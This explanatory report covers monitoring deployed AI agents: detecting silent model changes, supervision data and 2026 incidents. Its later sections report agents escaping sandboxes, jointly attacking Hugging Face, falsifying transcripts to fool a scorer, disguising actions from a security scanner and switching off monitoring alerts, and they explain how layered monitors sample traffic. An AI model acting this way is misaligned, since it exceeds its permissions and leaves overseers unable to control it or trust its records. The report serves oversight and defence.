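The researchers tested the single-token method on 290 altered versions of five small models. Some alterations were as slight as one step of fine-tuning, a single adjustment of the model's weights based on one conversation. The method had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for a comparison of longer answers. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 with the single-token method, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer answers. The margins of error for the single-token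 method and the algebra test overlap, so the saving in cost is clearer than the gain in accuracy. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, a common technique that changes a model's weights much less.

### How often real endpoints changed

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 endpoints from 10 companies every hour for more than four months, though they followed some endpoints for only part of that period. They compared each day's 24 readings with those of the day before. They recorded a suspected change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

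| Company | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years of monitoring | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 19 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 8 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
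| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1 |
| All | 37 | 42.8 | 0.86 | 189 |

The average was 0.86 changes a year, but the rate varied widely between companies. OpenAI's endpoints had no detected changes over 6.9 endpoint-years, which, by the rule of three, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 changes a year. DeepSeek's record covers only about five weeks of one endpoint, so it is almost uninformative. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The published weights do not change, but each hosting company chooses its own hardware, software and compression and can change them at any time, so these models may be less stable than customers expect.

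The true number of changes could be higher or lower. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so they may not be separate events. But the field study probably missed many changes of the size that the method caught in the laboratory, because S exceeds 1.0 only if token probabilities have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. That threshold is far too high to detect the small shift in the "The" and "It" example. Like any moving baseline, comparing each day with the previous one can also miss gradual change, so a company could introduce a new model over several weeks without triggering the alarm.

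The researchers could not verify most of the changes. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. An insurer with a large contract might get a fuller answer, but to ask, it would need to know when a change may have happened.

### When an endpoint returns only text

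Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, return log probabilities. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes from text output alone. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the response.

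Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model takes the most likely token, so it should give the same answer every time. But if two tokens are tied, small fluctuations in the computation decide between them and the answer varies. Even a slight change to the model will usually break the tie, and one of the two answers then disappears. To find prompts that produce these ties, the researchers send large numbers of very short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints.

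The method then collects 50 answers to each of five tied prompts as a baseline, and three new answers to each prompt at every check. Using a single prompt would cause many false alarms, because three answers to an evenly tied prompt all match by chance a quarter of the time. If the ties are exact and the answers are independent, this happens on all five prompts in only about one in a thousand checks.

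At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year, compared with $0.14 for log probabilities and $67 for the best competing text-only method at similar accuracy. In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. A customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model and received answers from the new one.

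Eight changes in 23 days is equivalent to about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the trial covered a different and mostly inexpensive set of endpoints over a much shorter period.

### A detected change may not matter

These methods detect differences in output, whether or not they are harmful. In one of the 37 suspected changes, which occurred at Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think the cause was probably a superficial change in how the system converts tokens to text. New processors or software can also shift the probabilities without affecting any decision on a claim. The researchers flag such cases deliberately because any systematic shift could make research harder to reproduce. The insurer has less reason to worry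 about a shift that leaves its payments the same.

A change in configuration can also trigger an alarm. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for detecting whether a reseller has secretly substituted a cheaper model for the one a customer pays for. The test repeatedly asks the model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours and compares its answers with those from a trusted endpoint. This works because models differ in which options they pick most often. With 250 requests, costing less than five US cents, the test detected most substitutions among 16 models. But for some models, it also raised an alarm when only the configuration had changed.

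The single-token method can also miss a change that matters, because it checks only the first token. A company could shorten a model's answers at busy times without affecting that token. The insurer should therefore treat an endpoint alarm as a reason to run its fixed set of test claims immediately, rather than as proof of a fault. If the results are normal, the insurer can record the date of the alarm and carry on. If overpayments increase a month later, that date will help it trace the cause.

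### Two declines that users noticed

Two developers have described faults that made their own models worse after release. In both cases, complaints from users revealed the problem.

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The company withdrew the update and examined why its review had missed the problem. Its offline evaluations, which test a model before release, had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test had seemed to like it. In a longer account, OpenAI adds that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, because some expert testers were more concerned about tone and style.

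Some of those testers had nevertheless said that the model felt slightly off. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that the favourable A/B results persuaded OpenAI to launch it anyway. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions.

The A/B test also had a more basic weakness, because a test that measures whether users like a model is likely to reward flattery. OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that training on it probably amplified the flattery. The insurer would have a similar problem if it trained its agent on customer satisfaction and then used satisfaction scores to check for drift, since overpaid customers tend to be satisfied.

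Between early August and early September 2025, three separate infrastructure faults intermittently made the answers of Anthropic's Claude models worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose weaker answers too often. Anthropic admits that its staff took too long to notice. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. The company began to investigate in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. According to its incident log, *Model output quality*, it had found the causes and introduced fixes by 12 September.

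An intermittent fault is hard to detect because most requests still work. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports that the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. If 16% of a monitor's queries had gone to faulty servers, the average log probabilities would have moved by only 16% of the full difference between faulty and healthy servers. That difference would have had to be very large, more than 6, to push S above 1.0.

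Agents are more exposed to such faults than people who ask single questions. The claims agent makes twelve calls per claim, so if each call had a 16% chance of reaching a faulty server, 88% of claims would include at least one such call (1 − 0.84^12). Many of these calls might still return a usable answer, but the insurer could expect problems in most claims rather than one in six.

A later case shows the limits of monitoring endpoints. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The company had resolved all three issues by 20 April 2026. The fault was in the software built around the model and did not affect the model service that other companies rent, so a monitor that queried that service every hour would have found nothing. The chatbot Grok had a comparable problem on the social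 network X in 2025, when altered standing instructions reached users three times. Its developer, xAI, blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

### How people supervise agents in use

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* is one of the few studies of deployed agents. Anthropic used two sources of data from late 2025 and early 2026. One was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built on its models. The other was its own coding agent, Claude Code, whose sessions it can follow from start to finish.

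The median Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose steadily, without jumping when Anthropic released new models, so better models are probably not the whole explanation. Users may have come to trust the agent with more ambitious work, and the product itself improved. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled by mid-February.

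Oversight also differs with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to newcomers approving each step in advance, which leaves little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

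A monitoring team would be misled if it attributed every change in approvals and interruptions to the agent. Suppose a company starts with 80% new users, who interrupt 5% of turns, and 20% experienced users, who interrupt 9%. The overall rate is 5.8%. If the proportions later reverse, the rate rises to 8.2%, even though the agent has not changed. The company can avoid this mistake by comparing rates among users with similar experience.

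When users interrupt Claude Code, the agent isn't necessarily at fault. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude Code also stops by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. A monitoring team should count these pauses separately from interruptions, because an agent that stops asking questions might look more reliable when it has only become less cautious.

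However, the figures do not prove that individual people change their habits. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was an unusually heavy user. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so part of the increase may come from users learning to change the settings. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time to separate these explanations.

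Human involvement also declines as tasks become harder. In the sample of customers' tool calls, people appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. People appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all calls, and only 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible, such as an e-mail to a customer. The claims agent makes one payment in the twelve calls needed to settle a claim, so about 8% of its calls on such claims are hard to reverse, roughly ten times the average. About half the calls in the sample came from software engineering, where users can usually test a result before relying on it, so the low average is a poor guide to an agent that handles money.

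### The limits of Anthropic's figures

Anthropic could study only customers of its own models, and agents built on other models may behave differently. Claude classified the tool calls, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data, so they validated the classifications on internal data where they could. These checks showed that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the figures of 73%, 87% and 67% are best treated as upper bounds. Many of the riskiest calls may have been tests. Anthropic cannot tell, for example, whether a cryptocurrency trade ordered by an agent took place.

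Anthropic also cannot reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session. Each request includes some context, such as instructions and earlier messages, but a task may involve many requests that do not refer to each other. If an agent divided a large transfer into five payments and made each in a new conversation, Anthropic would see five ordinary payments. Another limit is that the 0.8% is a share of tool calls rather than of agents or tasks, so agents that make many calls have more weight. An agent that edits a hundred files counts a hundred times as much as one that sends a single letter.

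### The rise of tools that take actions

In their article on monitoring agents at scale, Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agent tools that act directly, for example by editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The figures come from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They are based on downloads, so they don't show what agents did with the tools.

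Stein collected 177,436 publicly available tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted the tools into three groups: perception (such as reading a database), reasoning (such as doing calculations) and action (such as sending an e-mail). Fourteen experts checked samples of 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

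Action tools make up 36% of published tools but about 65% of downloads over the whole period, because popular servers contain more of them. Most of the increase in their share came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a web browser or a computer. Among tools from registered companies, the share of action tools rose even more, from 21% to 71%.

The increase is hard to interpret, partly because Stein could match download figures to only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. Each download of a server also counts as one use of every tool in it. If a server has nine tools that write to a database and one that reads it, a developer who downloads it only to read adds nine action uses and one perception use. Download figures also exclude tools that agents reach over the internet and include some that developers install but never use. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers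 are trying out.

The increase is also measured from the month MCP first appeared, when few tools were available to download. Monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so the first and last figures describe very different groups of users. Stein recorded the contents of older servers only once, in October 2025. If some of these servers began with tools for reading and later added tools for acting, the true share at the start was below 27% and the rise was steeper than reported.

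Stein's figures are compatible with Anthropic's figure of 0.8% for irreversible actions. Stein counts what developers install, while Anthropic counts what agents do, and most actions, such as editing a file, can be undone. But general-purpose tools make an agent's log less informative. The insurer can identify the kind of action from an entry for a payment tool, but an entry for a mouse click in a browser could mean anything from opening a page to approving a transfer, so the insurer would also have to record the page and the button. Stein's count of servers that could make payments also rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

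### Who can see what

No single party can see everything that might change in an agent. Srikumar and Nguyen note that the records of a bank's agents are spread across organisations that do not share them. In the insurer's case, four parties each see part of what might change.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the vendor) | Changes to the model, and each request with its context | Which requests belong to one claim, and what happens after its model answers |
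| Deployer (the insurer) | Full traces, payments, complaints and corrections by handlers | Changes to the model behind an unchanged label |
| Outside tester (a researcher) | Answers to its own questions, over time and across companies | The insurer's instructions, traces and customers |
| Tool or service provider (the insurer's bank) | Requests that reach its own service | The reason for a request, and often whether an agent sent it |

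These boundaries depend on who runs the agent. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it supplies both the model and the product, but it cannot do so when another company builds an agent on the same model. If a deployer runs an agent on its own computers with an open-weight model, the model's developer may see nothing. The bank would see more if the insurer used the agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose.

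The insurer can combine some of these views without waiting for a common system. Suppose its handlers start reversing more payments on a Thursday, and an hourly single-token check shows that the vendor's endpoint changed on Tuesday night. Neither fact proves that the model caused the reversals, but together they let the insurer ask the vendor about a specific change. Some companies refuse to discuss such changes, so the insurer should require the vendor to answer in their contract.

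## What the incidents of 2026 show about detection

Outside testers can establish that a model has changed, but not how long a company takes to notice that its own agent has done something it shouldn't have. Several incidents in 2026, most of them at AI developers, provide some evidence about this delay. A single incident can show that a long delay is possible, and sometimes why it happened, but a handful cannot establish how long companies usually take.

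A company may know about an incident for weeks before disclosing it, so the table gives the dates of detection and disclosure separately.

| Case | When it happened | When the responsible company knew | Who found it | When it was disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: an internal agent exposed data for two hours | March | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic: models breached three outside organisations during evaluations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
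| Google: an incident during a test | May | Unknown | Unknown | Confirmed in September |
| OpenAI: a long-running model evaded restrictions in internal use | Unknown, some weeks before 20 July | Unknown | OpenAI, while monitoring the model's use | 20 July |
| OpenAI: an agent opened non-public Medicare files in Australia | 18 June | August | Unknown | To the Australian government on 10 September |
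| OpenAI: agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face found the attack; OpenAI traced it to its own agents | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI: a model in training reached the internet from an isolated environment | September | Within 15 minutes | OpenAI's monitors | September; detection times on 29 October |

OpenAI learned of the Medicare case in August, between six and eleven weeks after its agent opened the files, depending on the day. It told the Australian government between ten days and almost six weeks later. At Meta, the two hours of exposure include both detection and response, assuming that somebody at the company ended it. The dates for Anthropic and Google give only upper limits on detection time. Anthropic disclosed its earliest breach three to four months after it happened, and Google confirmed its case after three to five months,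 but both may have known much sooner.

An average of these delays would be a poor estimate of how long detection usually takes. Unless they have a duty to report it, companies have little reason to publicise a harmless mistake they caught within minutes, so published delays may be longer than usual. But the published cases also exclude incidents that nobody has noticed yet, which may have the longest delays.

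Most of the cases also differ from the claims agent's situation. The attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's breaches, Google's case and OpenAI's September case all arose in tests or training rather than in customers' use of a product. And most involve unauthorised actions rather than drift.

OpenAI did find one worsening trend when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a training run that contributed to the main model involved, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A monitor that counted every case equally would have missed this. The claims agent's out-of-scope queries could likewise stay at 2% of actions while shifting from spouses' policies to strangers', so the insurer should also track how serious the queries are.

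### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, on an internal research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked in sandboxes (closed computing environments), and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents began exchanging messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

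OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes earlier warning signs. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, the day after agents had gained administrator rights over an internal service, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and identified the message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

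The agents' activity then overloaded the service, which failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the service, took it offline and rebuilt it. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detection and response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

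Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. An alarm had gone off two weeks before the attack, so by the earlier delay calculation, the main problem was the response delay.

The test may have made the alert seem less alarming. ExploitGym asks agents to break into systems, so responders had an innocent explanation for behaviour that looked like a break-in. The insurer could face the same problem when it tests its agent on fraudulent claims, because odd queries would seem normal. It could reduce the risk by listing in advance the systems the test may touch and stopping the test if the agent touches any others.

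The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and contained it, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, just over eight days after data first leaked from Hugging Face. It concerned new activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and nothing yet connected it to the attack. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

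OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the attack while it was happening. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. It had also seen the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might eventually have identified the source without OpenAI's help.

### How reliable the records are

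The investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt covers only part of what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two independent research organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but they state that they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

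According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the warnings in May and June, and of what OpenAI's staff did about them, therefore depends mainly on the company itself. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents and into whether a developer's planned remedies address them. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests publishing narrower findings first.

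The agents' own records were not fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, for example by making the record show a different command from the one they ran. The falsifications were small and aimed at fooling the automatic scorer, not people. The agents also made little attempt to alter their written reasoning, which often stated openly what they were doing.

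A trace is better evidence if the agent cannot edit it. The insurer should store the claims agent's traces where the agent has no write access, and compare the payments in them with the bank's statements. If a trace shows a payment of €140 and the statement shows €190, something is wrong even if every trace looks normal by itself.

### Would better monitoring have caught it sooner?

OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour during the July tests, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language article *OpenAI*. These monitors are meant to detect conduct the company does not intend, such as deception or unauthorised actions. OpenAI had concentrated them on uses it considered riskier, such as its employees' coding agents.

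OpenAI later replayed the recorded incident with an expanded monitoring system. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff could have stopped the agents in time.

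The replay probably overstates how well the system would have done. OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, which makes the incident an easy test. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI's timeline also records agents reaching an outside website just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before data first leaked from Hugging Face. A warning "more than 30 hours" before the breach probably followed a later escape, on the night of 9 July. By then, agents could have been reaching the internet for almost two days.

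Staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June, so a change to OpenAI's rules in August may matter more than the faster detector. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

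The September case is better evidence about detection, because the incident was new and the system was live. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days. The case shows that a delay of minutes is achievable, although one success is not enough to estimate how many incidents the monitors miss.

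OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered detection system. Activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, screen the traffic using little compute. A model-based reviewer then examines what the probes flag, and an investigative agent reconstructs the suspicious cases. For sensitive work, an automated investigation also compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

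Because the probes may miss unfamiliar misbehaviour, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic the probes did not flag. If each occurrence is sampled independently, a fault that the probes always miss would have to occur 59 times before the chance of sampling it at least once reached 95%.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor of internal use flagged every interaction that employees had reported, along with others they had not. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, although many of these came from deliberate tests. The unreported interactions are a good reason not to rely on staff reports alone, but the comparison cannot show how many faults both the monitor and the employees missed.

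### Monitoring as a condition of use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, then stopped that use until the monitoring was better. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often looked for a way round them.

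In one internal OpenAI evaluation, the model worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible and found a real improvement. It had been told to post the results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked participants to publish them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to publish there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting submissions cite it. No harm resulted, but OpenAI could not take the information back.

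In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised the attempt so the scanner would not recognise it. Each step could look acceptable alone, as with the five split transfers discussed earlier. But the model openly described its purpose in its comments to the user and its written reasoning, so a monitor that read the whole sequence had a good chance of catching it.

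OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had missed these failures. The company paused internal access and used the incidents to build new evaluations. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the model to remember them better. The forgetting resembles the goal drift that researchers induced in the stock-trading experiments, but OpenAI gives no figures for comparison.

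OpenAI then added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions as it develops. If the monitor detects signs that the model is evading a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the session and can resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had intervened. This arrangement still depends on users reading alerts carefully, and users who want the work finished may be tempted to dismiss them.

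To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. That judgement seems generous in at least one case, in which the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out. The model may also have acted differently in the replays, so part of the improvement could be chance.

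OpenAI restored limited internal access after these tests, and by 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. Monitoring clearly served as a precondition here. The company suspended use, added a monitor with the power to interrupt, tested it on known failures, and only then resumed. But the condition covered only one kind of use. On the day OpenAI published this account, its investigators linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, which had come from tests without such monitoring.

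After that attack, OpenAI applied similar conditions more widely. In August it announced that many training runs and tests of its Astra models would remain paused until they met stricter security requirements. It also extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

In September, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before further frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, and OpenAI acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI is hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the proposal covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. The proposal recommends live monitoring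 that catches as many misaligned actions as possible, tamper-proof transcripts, and alerts that call a person and automatically pause the run.

The proposal also recommends hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model during training. Otherwise, the model could learn to write reasoning that earns high rewards but leaves out what a monitor most needs.

The proposal has clear limits as a precedent for governing deployed agents. It covers only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and not internal or external deployment. OpenAI also described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It resumed frontier training on 1 October, two days after publishing the proposal, while still developing a framework for these practices.

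In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI states that it has introduced safety cases, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal to external use, and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. OpenAI set these requirements itself, so their force depends on whether it will delay a valuable model when the evidence is weak. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that it is willing to do so at least some of the time.

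### Faster alarms or tighter access

Better monitoring would most plausibly have sped up detection in the Medicare case. The agent opened the files on a single day, and OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn of it. A daily comparison of the files an agent opens with those its task requires could have reduced that delay to about a day. Only an access limit or prior approval could have kept the files private, because the comparison would have run after the agent opened them.

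The Hugging Face attack showed the need for both tighter access and a different response to monitoring. If the staff had stopped the tests on 27 June and resumed them only after closing every route to the internet, the attack would probably not have happened. Anthropic's breaches are a stronger case for tighter access, since a properly isolated test cannot reach a real organisation. Monitoring might have prevented the later breaches if it had revealed the earliest one in time. At Meta, a faster alarm could have saved at most two hours, so narrower permissions would probably have helped more. Too little is public about Google's case to say which remedy would have worked better.

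Human review came only 18 minutes after the September escape, but that was still too late to keep the model off the internet. In response, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and gives them an offline collection of web pages instead, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. But when OpenAI had agents attack the new environment, they still found ways out of some of the virtual machines meant to contain them. OpenAI fixed those flaws and added monitoring checks for agents that try to communicate secretly. Restricting access leaves less for monitoring to catch, but monitoring is still needed to detect when a barrier fails.

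The monitor needs protection too. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened or switched off some of its monitoring alerts during two internal coding tasks. The insurer should therefore prevent the claims agent from changing its own alarm thresholds, and should raise an alarm whenever the monitor stops reporting.

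## Surveys and workshops on how much monitoring is done

Most organisations that use agents are not AI developers, and few of them publish a report when something goes wrong. Evidence about their monitoring comes mainly from workshops that NIST held with practitioners and from surveys by companies that sell monitoring software. Practitioners at the workshops explained why monitoring is difficult, and the surveys give a rough idea of how many organisations attempt it.

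### Whom NIST asked

In April and May 2025, Rao and colleagues held three online workshops for federal staff (33 people), invited outside experts (26) and the NIST AI Consortium (157). These figures add up to 216, but Rao and colleagues put the total at over 250. The participants included about 200 outside experts, as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies. The researchers asked what organisations monitor now, what they would like to monitor and what prevents them from doing so. They also collected 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.

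From this material they derived six categories of monitoring, each with a guiding question. The last column applies them to the claims agent.

| Category | NIST's question | What the insurer might check |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Whether experienced handlers would have made the same decisions |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Whether the payment function responds, and what each claim costs |
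| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether handlers read the drafts and customers understand the letters |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Whether a forged receipt contains hidden instructions to the agent |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether refusal letters give the reasons that the rules require |
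| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether refusals fall more heavily on customers who write poorly |

Continuous behavioural monitoring falls mostly under the categories of functionality, human factors and security. An insurer that tracks only its agent's response times and costs can truthfully say it monitors the agent, but it covers only the operational category.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. The difference may also reflect who attended. At the largest workshop, where participants could choose more than one role, about 84 of the 157 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors.

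The workshops are evidence of expert opinion. Rao and colleagues did not test any monitoring method or count how many organisations face each obstacle. They report a "growing consensus" that monitoring is necessary, but the participants had chosen to attend a workshop on monitoring, which weakens that evidence. Rao and colleagues began their literature review with five papers, including the one in which Stein and Dunlop argue for monitoring after release, and Stein later reviewed a draft of the NIST report, so the report's agreement with Stein and Dunlop is not independent confirmation. The literature review stopped at papers from June 2025 and therefore predates all the incidents of 2026.

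### What gets in the way

Participants complained that they had no agreed standard to monitor against, and often did not know what to measure. They wanted baselines, and thresholds at which a deviation would trigger a review. A general standard could not supply all of these, because useful measures depend on the task. For example, the share of queries about the wrong customer is useful for monitoring a claims agent but not an agent that writes code. One participant said teams calculated their metrics so differently that the organisation couldn't build common monitoring tools.

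They also mentioned two ways measurement can go wrong. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. The streetlight effect is measuring whatever is easy to measure. The insurer could run into both problems by judging its agent on cost per claim, which appears on the bill, instead of on wrongful refusals, which someone has to look for.

Correct answers are often missing, and some arrive very late. A wrongly refused customer may not complain but may leave the insurer when the policy comes up for renewal. Participants noted that tracking such effects takes long observation periods and extra logging.

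Logs are scattered even within one organisation. Rao and colleagues cite work on multi-agent systems, where communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. Suppose the insurer splits its agent into seven, as Allianz did for Project Nemo, and the agents run on computers whose clocks differ by two seconds. The combined log could then show a payout before the cover check that preceded it, and a test that checks the order of calls would raise a false alarm. A shared claim number and a counter that increases with each step would prevent this. Combining logs from different companies is legally as well as technically difficult, because the logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent. Some employees also use AI services through personal accounts, which leave no record with their employer.

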